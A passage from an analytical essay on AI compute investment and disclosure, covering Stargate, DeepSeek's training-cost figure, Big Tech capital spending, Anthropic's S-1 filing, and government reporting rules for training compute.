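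The new facts on 21 January were the size of the total and the president's support. The Information presented Stargate as Altman's answer to two problems, the shortage of servers from Microsoft and Musk's closeness to Trump. OpenAI also wanted to reach suppliers, and ten days later it invited firms with land, power and construction skills to submit proposals. Because the project needed many partners, its size would have been hard to keep secret.

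Musk replied on X that the partners didn't have the money. Asked about this in Davos, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that he was good for his $80 billion, referring to a data center budget that Microsoft had announced on 3 January. Neither man announced new spending in his reply.

Some of the plan has since changed. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in March 2026 that it had dropped plans to expand the Abilene project, although the builder was still completing six more buildings there for OpenAI and Oracle. A rival that matched the total announced in January 2025 would have been matching planned spending.

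### Investment plans in other countries

Several governments announced large AI plans around the same time, and commentators often described them as replies to Stargate. Most had begun earlier.

| Plan | Announced | Earlier step |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan, including a twentyfold increase in public computing by 2030 | 13 January 2025 | Government commissioned it in July 2024 |
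| Bank of China, 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion) for the AI industry over five years | 23 January 2025 | State AI fund of 60 billion yuan set up on 17 January |
| France, €109 billion, mostly for data centers | 9 February 2025 | Paris AI summit planned since 2024 |
| European Union, €200 billion, called InvestAI | 11 February 2025 | "AI factories" program launched in January 2024 |

The British plan came out eight days before Stargate, so it can't have been a response. The Bank of China announced its plan two days after Stargate, which is too soon for a state bank to have drafted a five-year lending program from scratch, though it may have hurried the announcement. The European Commission compared the "gigafactories" in its program with CERN, the European physics laboratory, and wanted about 100,000 advanced chips in each. Of the total, €150 billion came from companies that had organized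 their own initiative.

France is the exception, because President Macron named Stargate himself. "This is the equivalent for France of what the United States announced with Stargate", he said, calling it "the same ratio" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The claim holds per head of population, since €109 billion (about $112 billion) was 22% of Stargate's total and France has about a fifth as many people as the United States. Relative to the size of its economy, France had promised about twice as much. Macron was also comparing all the pledges for France with a single American project.

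Stargate probably influenced how Macron added up and presented the French total, but it is less likely to have caused the investments themselves. Between €30 billion and €50 billion was to come from the UAE and €20 billion from the Canadian investor Brookfield. Fortune's *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025) shows that Macron and the UAE's president signed the agreement behind the UAE's share three days before Macron announced the total, and deals of that size normally take months. MGX, which was expected to provide the first of the UAE's money, was also a founding shareholder in Stargate, so one of France's main backers knew about Stargate's size before the public did.

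Some of Macron's advisers and critics wanted to go further. On 10 February the French research group Groupe d'études géopolitiques proposed, in *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025), that France secure computing capacity equal to 10% of America's, in proportion to its GDP. That would mean 5 or 6 gigawatts by 2028, at a cost of €200–250 billion. The paper also suggested that Europe raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 4% to 16% by 2030, to match its share of the world economy.

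A target of this kind rises automatically whenever the United States announces more. Britain sized its fleet similarly before 1914, and it needed accurate German figures to do so. If governments adopted such ratios, every published American total would help determine a French or European budget. However, the group was only making a proposal, and Macron pledged less than half of what it recommended.

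### What DeepSeek's $5.576 million covered

DeepSeek published its figure four weeks before Stargate, on 26 December 2024, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company had trained the V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules. The cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2:

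| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The training run took about 57 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek said the total covered only the official training run, not earlier research or trial runs of designs, algorithms and data. The total also left out salaries and the price of the chips. At the New Carlisle ratio of about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, buying 2,048 chips and a data center to hold them would cost roughly $100 million, 18 times the published figure.

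The figure was nonetheless believable. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token passes through only 37 billion. The formula for dense models works approximately for such a model if P is the number of active parameters:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a sixth of SemiAnalysis's estimate for GPT-4. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to reach a similar total, 2.9 × 10^24. It also predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million reported.

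Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model of similar quality, took 30.84 million H100-hours, 11 times as many as V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, also about 11 times V3's total. The two companies therefore got roughly the same number of operations out of each chip-hour, and DeepSeek saved chip-hours mainly by choosing a design that needed far fewer operations.

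DeepSeek explained the design in detail and let anyone download the model, so rivals learned how it was built as well as its training cost, as they had with GPT-3.

### A month's delay, then $600 billion

Investors largely ignored the $5.576 million figure when it came out. On 20 January, the day before the Stargate announcement, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and made it available in a free app. By the following weekend the app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's download chart in the United States. On Monday, 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, a loss of roughly $600 billion in market value. The stock later recovered part of the loss, the news site Harici reported.

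The figure alone was apparently not enough to alarm the market, since Nvidia's shares did not fall in December. A product that millions of people could try made investors care, much as ChatGPT had alarmed Google. They then took the lowest available figure as the cost of that product, though it covered V3 and not the extra training that had produced R1. Nvidia's shares fell because investors bet that companies able to train good models so cheaply would buy fewer chips.

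The big American companies reported their results over the next ten days, and none of them cut back. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend a combined $320 billion in 2025, 44% more than the year before, according to TheWrap's *Meta, Google, Amazon & Microsoft to Spend a Combined $320 Billion*. Their plans have grown ever since. The figures below are in billions of dollars. Those for actual spending come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, and those for 2026 come from a later post on the same blog, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

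| Company | Plan for 2025, early 2025 | Spent in 2025 | Plan for 2026, January 2026 | Plan for 2026, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 100 | 135 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 75 | 92 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 60–65 | 72 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 80 (year to June 2025) | 118 | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | about 320 | 416 | over 640 | 720–740 |

Companies had settled much of the 2025 total before either event. Microsoft had announced its $80 billion on 3 January. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said in October 2024 that spending would rise in 2025, as the technology writer M.G. Siegler recalled. Meta had told investors the same month to expect significant growth, and in December had announced a giant data center in Louisiana. Zuckerberg published Meta's $60–65 billion budget three days after Stargate, and said that the company would end the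 year with more than 1.3 million chips. The timing suggests that he wanted to be compared with OpenAI, but Meta must have started preparing a budget of that size before Stargate was announced.

Alphabet's figure is stronger evidence that the January news changed spending plans. The company announced $75 billion when analysts had expected around $60 billion, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Fails to Deter $325 Billion Gamble of the Century* (2025). But the analysts may have underestimated a budget that was already set.

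Amazon's executives avoided stating a total for 2025, but said that the $26.3 billion spent in the last quarter of 2024 would be representative of each quarter in 2025, which implies about $105 billion for the year. Siegler compared the companies' figures and declared Amazon the winner.

### How a low figure can spur rivals

Stargate's published total of $500 billion puts obvious pressure on rivals. DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million can put just as much pressure on them, though less obviously, because a cheaper way to train models means each dollar spent on computing buys more.

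Suppose a new technique cuts the cost of training a model of a given quality by two thirds. If developers then do twice as much training, they spend a third less than before, but if they do five times as much, they spend two thirds more. Investors who sold Nvidia on 27 January expected something like the first response, while executives predicted the second. The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025) reported that Sundar Pichai of Google said DeepSeek would add to demand by showing how to make AI cheaper and by opening new lines of research. *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* reported that Jassy also rejected the idea that cheaper models would reduce total spending. Both men were defending budgets they had just announced, but spending has since risen, as they predicted.

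A low figure can also make the leader think its lead is smaller. Before DeepSeek's release, an American developer could reasonably have assumed that China's shortage of advanced chips would keep Chinese models well behind. A strong model trained on 2,048 restricted chips undermined that belief, and Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, leaders who learn that a rival is close take fewer precautions, sometimes far fewer. Altman's reaction is consistent with this. On the day Nvidia fell, he called R1 impressive for its price, said it was invigorating to have a new competitor, and said OpenAI would bring some of its releases forward. Four days later, OpenAI launched a small reasoning model, o3-mini, and made it available to free ChatGPT users.

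A small training figure can make competing look feasible to developers further behind. On 30 January India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that the government had secured 18,693 AI chips for a public computing program and that India would build its own large language model. He noted that DeepSeek had trained on about 2,000 chips and ChatGPT on about 25,000, while India would have about 15,000 high-end chips. No other official reaction to the events of that January cites a training figure so directly. DeepSeek's figure did not prompt the program, which dated from March 2024 and originally had a target of 10,000 chips, but it gave Vaishnaw a reason to believe, or at least to say, that India already had enough chips.

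Stargate's total could have discouraged India, as news of a distant leader can in the contest models, and DeepSeek's could have encouraged it.

### Two events and one set of budgets

Separating the effects of Stargate and DeepSeek would require a company that knew about one and not the other. None existed. Microsoft had announced its budget before R1 or Stargate appeared. Those two came a day apart, and Meta, Alphabet and Amazon then announced their budgets within about two weeks of both. What outsiders can see for each company is

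change in budget = effect of Stargate + effect of DeepSeek + effect of everything else

and only the left side has a number. Alphabet's $15 billion above expectations could mean that Stargate added $15 billion and DeepSeek nothing. It could equally mean that Stargate added $25 billion and DeepSeek took away $10 billion, or that demand from Google's cloud customers explains it all.

The two signals could also have strengthened each other. An executive who saw a rival raise $500 billion while a Chinese company showed that each dollar could go further had more reason to spend than either piece of news alone would have given. The equation above does not include this interaction.

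Spending before and after January 2025 might at least show whether Stargate and DeepSeek together changed anything. Epoch AI added up the quarterly capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle and fitted a single exponential curve across January 2025, from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. Spending grew by 72% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. Annual growth also changed little. Spending by the four largest companies rose 63% in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Plan Massive $320 Billion AI Spend for 2025*, and 66% in 2025, according to Platformonomics' figures.

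This rules out a dramatic jump but not a modest one. Growth of 78% instead of 66% over one year would raise spending by about 7%, or $30 billion on the 2025 total. An effect of that size is larger than most countries' AI budgets, yet it could fall within Epoch AI's margin of error.

The series may also end too soon. After ChatGPT and the "code red" at Google, the company took more than a year to noticeably speed up its data center construction, as Platformonomics points out. If the lag was similar this time, a reaction to January 2025 would appear mostly in 2026. The four companies plan to spend about 75% more in 2026 than in 2025, a faster rise than the year before. But by then they also had far more customers, and those sales were reason enough to build. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled from a year earlier and Microsoft's Azure grew 48%, according to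 *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

### Were rivals already racing as hard as they could?

Perhaps there is so little evidence of an effect because disclosure could hardly have made rivals race harder. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made this argument in 2025 in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo had previously believed that openness about progress toward AGI would intensify the race and favor whoever cut corners. He changed his mind because he came to think the race was happening anyway and rivals would be "racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless".

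His other reason was that he expected China's government to find out through spying what American labs were doing, whether or not the American public knew. He noted that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. On this view, secrecy mostly keeps information from the people who might slow the race down.

The argument is about AGI milestones, but it applies at least as well to training figures, which say less. It amounts to a claim about a ceiling:

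actual investment = the smaller of what a company wants and what it can get

A company that wants 150,000 chips may want 200,000 after a rival's announcement. But if its suppliers can deliver only 100,000, it will still receive 100,000 unless it can secure more supply.

Executives have often talked as if they were at or near it. In July 2024 Pichai said that underinvesting was a dramatically greater risk for Google than overinvesting. In January 2025 Nadella spoke of the folly of slowing down. In October 2026, according to Fitzgerald, Jassy called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said that spreading the spending over 25 years would be more convenient but wasn't an option. These statements show a strong wish to invest, at least as executives describe it to the shareholders paying for it.

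The companies' spending in 2025 is less consistent with the idea that money limited them. If the four had been spending all they could early in the year, they couldn't have gone on to spend much more that same year. Excluding Microsoft, whose plan covered a different twelve months, they planned to spend about $240 billion and spent $298 billion, 24% more. All four together took in $580 billion in cash from their operations in 2025 and had about $164 billion left after capital expenditure of $416 billion. They had room to respond to a rival's figure, whether or not one influenced them.

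Microsoft, one of the best-placed companies in the race, even chose to slow down for some months. In late 2024 it delayed construction, abandoned leases for gigawatts of data center capacity and told investors to expect slower growth in spending, though it reversed that guidance a quarter later. Platformonomics, which calls the episode "The Big Pause", notes that Microsoft was renegotiating its relationship with OpenAI at the time.

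Anthropic also held back on computing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that some players were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and in February 2026 that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of the others. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, thought Anthropic would suffer for having underestimated demand. As the title indicates, OpenAI was by then promoting its compute lead to investors. A company that has chosen to spend less is the kind that a rival's figure could push to spend more.

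Physical limits give the ceiling argument more support. OpenAI could not get enough servers from Microsoft in 2024. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that bans on shipments of advanced chips were the company's problem, and that money never had been. He could not buy H100s from Nvidia, whatever was announced in Washington. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its plan for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply.

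Limits like these affect companies differently. OpenAI got around its shortage by turning to Oracle and then to the Stargate partners. In 2025, by contrast, xAI had secured Nvidia's chips for its second large cluster but still had to raise the money to pay for them, according to SemiAnalysis. A rival's published total can help a founder persuade investors, though it doesn't increase the supply of chips. Even in an industry-wide shortage, a company frightened by a competitor can outbid others for the available chips. That speeds up one developer at another's expense, raises prices, and gives chipmakers a reason to build more factories for later years.

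Kokotajlo also posted *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* on the LessWrong forum, where it met a version of this objection. One commenter accepted that China might learn American secrets but doubted that American companies spy on each other nearly as well, so disclosure could still speed up domestic rivals. They also thought that publishing internal results and giving outsiders access to models would help competitors by "helping motivate and secure very large investments". Another commenter answered that people in the industry and their investors already know roughly what is happening, while the public can dismiss it as hype. A third possibility raised in the thread was that forced openness would reduce investment, because secrets that a company must share are worth less to it.

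By late 2026, spending looked closer to its limit than it had in January 2025. According to Fitzgerald, the four companies' cash flow after capital expenditure fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September, from $209 billion a year earlier, and was negative in the latest quarter for Amazon, Google and Meta. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its results, even though it had not raised its spending plan, and Amazon's dropped about 7%. When investors punish spending, it is harder for a company to answer a rival's announcement with a larger one. Even so, Amazon, Google and Meta all said they would spend more in 2027.

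Kokotajlo's claim also applies more to investment than to care. Even when a developer has every chip it can get, no physical limit stops it from testing a model for less time and releasing it sooner. When Altman promised to bring releases forward in January 2025, OpenAI was already short of servers and had just announced the largest data center project in history, but it could still shorten its schedule.

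## What filings, regulators and outside estimates already reveal

How much a published training figure spurs rivals depends on what they would have known without it. Much of the Stargate plan was public before OpenAI announced it, and rivals may be nearly as well informed about each other's computing in general. They can read a company's budget in a stock-market filing and buy satellite photographs of its data centers. Some governments also collect training figures directly.

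### Anthropic's registration statement

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement (an S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which posts it online. Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026 and has amended it several times. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56–63 billion before fees, enough for about six quarters of computing at its latest rate of spending. Investors can sue over false figures in an S-1, so rivals have more reason to trust it than a chief executive's post on X.

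Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). That was 58% of revenue, up from 48% a quarter earlier. About half the money went on capacity booked at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts.

Anthropic's future commitments are more useful to a rival, because they are a guide to computing power that doesn't exist yet. In the first S-1, they were $542–567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A week later the company reported $895.4 billion, "substantially all" for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About $448 billion of this falls before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending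 exposes AI’s profit problem*). That averages roughly $105 billion a year, more than two and a half times the current rate.

The October version left the larger total blank, and that total also includes purchases and leases signed after 30 September, so Anthropic did not order $330 billion of computing in a week. A competitor who read the two numbers as successive measurements of the same quantity would have been reacting partly to a change in what Anthropic counted.

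Outsiders had come close to the smaller number before Anthropic published anything. 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, relayed a tally The Information compiled in early September from public statements and earlier reporting. Later that month Reuters saw a draft of the prospectus, and Gruber (2026) quoted its total in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*.

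| Source of the total, 2026 | Anthropic's future computing commitments |
|---|---|
| The Information's tally, 6 September | up to $517 billion |
| Draft prospectus seen by Reuters, late September | $518 billion |
| First public S-1, 26 October | $542–567 billion |
| Amended S-1, 2 November | $895.4 billion |

The match between the first two rows is partly luck, since they may not cover the same contracts. The Information had warned that Anthropic might have signed deals it hadn't announced. Its tally included up to $45 billion for servers rented from SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month. By the time of the S-1, Anthropic had signed several more deals with SpaceX, and the total was up to $120.5 billion through 2029. So rivals did learn something from the filing, mostly about the newest contracts.

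Some rivals already knew about Anthropic's use of computing because they had sold it. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all supply Anthropic and develop AI models of their own. Anthropic listed this among its business risks, writing that the three big cloud companies may "gain insight" into its operations and compute needs that could shape their own strategies. Anthropic was describing a possibility, not an incident, and a supplier may keep its cloud business separate from its AI lab. But OpenAI and Meta don't supply Anthropic, so they had more to learn from the filing than Google did.

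According to Rijo, Anthropic added a warning to its amended S-1 that its internal estimates suggest it "may imminently" reach what its safety policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This may be the filing's most provocative passage. A competitor could read it as news that Anthropic's models are about to speed up the company's research. Companies normally treat such information as highly sensitive, but Anthropic disclosed it here because it had a duty to warn investors.

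### From a bill to a growth rate

Epoch AI needed only a few of these numbers to work out how fast Anthropic is growing. You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compared the third-quarter bill, close to $40 billion on an annualized basis, with the $433 million that Anthropic spent in 2023. That is a 91-fold increase in a little over three years, and

91^(1/3.1) ≈ 4.3

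so spending has roughly quadrupled each year, against a tripling at OpenAI. The expensive short-term capacity inflates the result only slightly. If it cost twice as much as long-term capacity, the quarter's computing would have been worth $7.4 billion at long-term prices, and the growth rate would still be about 3.9.

A rival can take the arithmetic further. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, as Epoch AI noted. If that spending has risen steadily, its annual rate in the third quarter was about $55 billion. Anthropic would catch up after t years, where

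40 × 4^t = 55 × 3^t

This gives t ≈ 1.1, or the autumn of 2027. The estimate is fragile because neither company can keep multiplying its spending for long, but an OpenAI executive could already present it to a board using only public inputs, none of which is a training compute total.

Accounting differences also make the comparison less fair. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, when cloud companies host Anthropic's models, Anthropic books all the revenue as its own and pays for the computing. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from such services and didn't pay for the computing. The same work for the same customer would therefore have raised Anthropic's computing bill but not OpenAI's. The difference is large because more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud companies' marketplaces. Anthropic may also be unable to move that computing to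 research, the use that would worry a rival most.

### What the accounts leave out

*Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) lists what Anthropic did not report: the number of tokens its models process for customers, the revenue and cost per token, how much of its contracted capacity suppliers have delivered, how much of that capacity is in use, and how much it pays each cloud company. Anthropic also had not filed its computing contracts, although SEC rules call for companies to file contracts on which their business substantially depends.

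Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to ask for this information for investors' sake. They point out that oil producers already have to report their output and cost per barrel. Anthropic typically orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it resembles an airline that must pay for leased aircraft whether or not it fills the seats.

Competitors would benefit as well. Anyone who knew how many tokens Anthropic served, and roughly how much computing each one takes, could work out roughly how much computing went to serving them and subtract it from the total to estimate what was left for research and training. A rule written to protect shareholders could reveal much about how a company divides its computing among customers, research and other uses.

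Without those figures a rival can work out only a ceiling. At the October market rate of $2.74 an hour, $9.9 billion would rent about 3.6 billion H100-hours. Using the same 4 × 10^14 operations per second as before,

3.6 billion × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 5 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about ten times the largest known training run. Anthropic's bill would be the same whether it spent the quarter on one enormous run, on several ordinary ones, or mostly on answering customers' queries.

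Before Anthropic published its accounts, Epoch AI used The Information's reporting to estimate that the company spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. It calculated the second figure from leaked projections of $4.5 billion in revenue and a 40% gross margin. The accounts showed revenue of $4.6 billion, so the projections were close on at least that point.

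Other AI developers disclosed their finances before Anthropic did. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed spending by category when they sold shares in January 2026. Google and Meta have reported their finances for years, but their company-wide figures combine AI training with search, advertising and cloud services. OpenAI's figures have become public through testimony and its statements to investors. According to 龙, OpenAI planned in April to have 30 gigawatts of computing by 2030, and in August it raised its forecast of computing costs to about $750 billion.

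### What developers must tell governments

Securities law protects investors, so nearly everything it demands becomes public. Governments that regulate AI more often collect figures in confidence.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the most disclosure. Any company training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the work, its security measures and its safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. Using the European Commission's figure for the H100's peak speed, that is about 101,000 chips, nearly the same size as Colossus when xAI switched it on.

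Only officials received these reports. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that forbids releasing information the president deems confidential, unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defense. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports that would cover training planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day before the Stargate announcement, and the proposed rule never took effect.

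The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The Act assumes developers will know before training finishes because they reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission can learn of a large run while it is under way. Developers must also keep technical documentation that includes the compute, time and energy used in training, and provide it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request.

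The Act requires officials who handle these documents to protect trade secrets. Developers must give some technical information to businesses that build on their models, but not training compute. The Commission must keep an up-to-date public list of models with systemic risk. A rival learns little about a model's compute from seeing it listed, because a model can far exceed the compute threshold, as Grok 4 did by a factor of about 50.

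California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses compute only to decide which companies it covers and doesn't require them to report a compute total to anyone. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and these summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe the kind of material removed and give a reason.

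European officials can therefore obtain a model's compute total, and American officials could do so for about fifteen months. Neither system gave the total to competitors. A developer that says a compute figure is too sensitive to publish may already have prepared it for a regulator.

### Telling someone before the run begins

*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* starts from a pledge that sixteen AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They promised to assess the risks of their models, including before and during training where appropriate, and to be open about how they did it. If publishing some information would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, they would instead share it with trusted parties such as their home governments. The paper's list of information to share includes a training run's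 expected compute and dates, the company's prior risk assessment, and its plans for managing risks during training.

Under this division, officials know the size of a training run before it starts, which is the figure a rival would most like to have. The added risk of a leak depends on who else has that figure.

Companies already share some secrets widely, and Anthropic's finances are an example. Reuters saw the draft prospectus four weeks before Anthropic published it, and The Information obtained the company's 2025 projections during that year. Rijo counted 22 underwriters on the cover of the S-1, and lawyers, lenders and chip suppliers handle related documents. If each underwriter independently had a 5% chance of leaking a particular number, the chance of at least one leak would be 68%. Giving the number to a regulator with the same 5% chance would raise that only to 69%.

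A compute total for a future run is different, because a bank doesn't need to know it. If only the company's own staff know the number, giving it to the same regulator adds almost the whole 5%. Developers therefore have a better case for objecting to reporting before training than for objecting to reporting their spending. Reporting only a range would reduce the damage. An official who knows that a run will use between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP can prepare for it, but a competitor who obtained that range would not know whether to plan for a $140 million run or a $1.4 billion one.

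### Counting chips from outside

Large AI data centers are hard to hide. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so analysts at groups such as Epoch AI can estimate a building's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then check that estimate against construction and electricity permits.

Power capacity then gives a rough idea of cost. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. At that price, the 14.8 gigawatts in The Information's tally of Anthropic's deals would cost about $560 billion to build, regardless of who pays.

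Outsiders can also estimate the largest run a site could support. If all 700,000 or so H100-equivalents at the Anthropic–Amazon site in New Carlisle worked on one model for 30 days at 40% of peak speed, they would perform about 7 × 10^26 operations, nearly one and a half times Grok 4's total. A rival who has seen the photographs doesn't need an announcement to know such a run is possible, though the photographs don't show whether Anthropic will ever use the whole site this way.

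These methods work best for developers that put their chips in one place. Epoch AI could say a lot about xAI's Colossus but less about Anthropic, which rents from several cloud companies. For OpenAI, it estimated about 1.7 million H100-equivalents from 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025.

Google's computing power is harder to estimate, because outsiders can't see how it divides its chips among its AI lab, its cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its median estimates put OpenAI narrowly ahead of DeepMind, but the ranges overlap so much that DeepMind could have been ahead. Epoch was more confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and thought SpaceXAI was probably fifth. By the logic of the race models, an official DeepMind figure might matter, because the two leaders could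 learn from it whether they are close.

Governments can watch each other in the same way. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world total is growing about 3.3 times a year. A developer that knows its own capacity can use this rate to tell whether it is gaining or losing ground on the industry, without information from any competitor.

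Epoch AI also published a case study of how Anthropic pays for its expansion, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), more than two months before the S-1 appeared. It concluded that a lack of money was unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth of frontier compute. Competitors hoping that Anthropic would run out of money therefore had reason to give up that hope in August.

### The missing figure for each model

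All of this describes companies and buildings. Outsiders know far less about the compute that went into any one model, and in December 2026 three writers at Our World in Data, a research and statistics site, asked companies to publish it. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) quotes recent promises by the heads of the two leading labs. Altman had said that OpenAI wanted to be "extremely transparent", and Amodei had written that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Reporting on security incidents or risk tests takes time to set up, but the companies already have their compute totals. Ritchie (2026) writes in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies need the numbers for regulators anyway and could publish them by the end of the day.

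Bachler and the other two want the figures because they would help show why AI is improving. Companies have trained models with more and more compute, and researchers have also found better ways to design and train them, which the article calls know-how. More compute requires chips from a handful of factories, and data centers and power plants that take years to build, and governments can restrict all of these. Know-how has no such limits. If most of the progress has come from compute, it could slow when companies run short of chips or electricity. If know-how has mattered more, models could keep improving very quickly and leave governments little time to respond.

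The article compares this with the Industrial Revolution. People living through it could see that output was growing, but needed to know whether this was due to better machines or to more people working longer hours. The number of workers and the hours in a day were limited, whereas machines could keep improving.

Our World in Data charts the compute used to train notable models since 1950. Epoch AI estimated most of the values indirectly, and its estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more. About half the models don't appear on the chart because researchers could not make even a rough estimate, and most of the missing ones are frontier models. Ritchie also describes a timeline of the models that led the field. The companies didn't report a compute total for any of them, and almost every leader of the past year lacks even an outside estimate.

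A 30-fold error is easily large enough to hide the answer. Epoch AI finds that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If better algorithms double effective compute every nine months, as the researchers cited earlier estimated, they multiply it by about 2.5 a year. Together the two would multiply effective compute by about 12.6 a year, and on a logarithmic scale raw compute would account for nearly two-thirds of that gain.

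Suppose a company releases a model a year after its last one, and the estimate for the new model shows the usual fivefold growth in training compute. If that estimate could be off by 30 times in either direction, compute could have grown 150-fold or fallen to a sixth. Growth of 150-fold would mean the company's progress came from more compute, while a fall would mean its researchers had made an extraordinary advance. Such errors largely cancel when averaged over dozens of models, so Epoch AI can put the long-run growth rate at between four and six times a year. But averaging helps little with the newest models, for which estimates are no longer available.

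A reader of Ritchie's post objected that companies count operations differently and that an operation on an older chip isn't worth the same as one on a newer system. Both points are fair, but the Frontier Model Forum's and the Commission's methods differed by a factor of only 2.5 in the earlier example, so even an inconsistent official total would be far better than an estimate that may be off by a factor of 30. The total would also have to include reasoning training and any teacher model. Otherwise, a company could appear to have made a leap in know-how when it had only moved the computing elsewhere.

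Precision of this kind would help rivals too. If an outside estimate of 10^26 FLOP could be off by a factor of 30 in either direction, the run could have cost anywhere from about $5 million to $4 billion at $2 per chip-hour. An official total would replace that range with one number and let competitors see whether the leader's latest gains came from chips or from know-how. Gains from chips would give a laggard a reason to buy more, while gains from know-how would make a large chip order look less worthwhile and hiring the leader's researchers look better.

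### What rivals can see and what they can't

| Quantity | Where a rival can find it | How good the information is |
|---|---|---|
| Data center sites and power | Satellite images, permits, announcements | Good for large sites, poorer for rented cloud capacity |
| Spending on compute | Securities filings, testimony, press reports | Precise for Anthropic, mixed with other business at Google and Meta |
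| Future commitments | Securities filings, supplier announcements | A total in dollars, though some contracts allow early cancellation |
| Chips available to each lab | Epoch AI's estimates | 1 million to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind |
| Compute per released model | Epoch AI's estimates, where they exist | Off by up to 30 times or more, and missing for most recent leaders |
| Compute planned for the next run | Confidential reports to regulators, in some cases | Almost nothing public |

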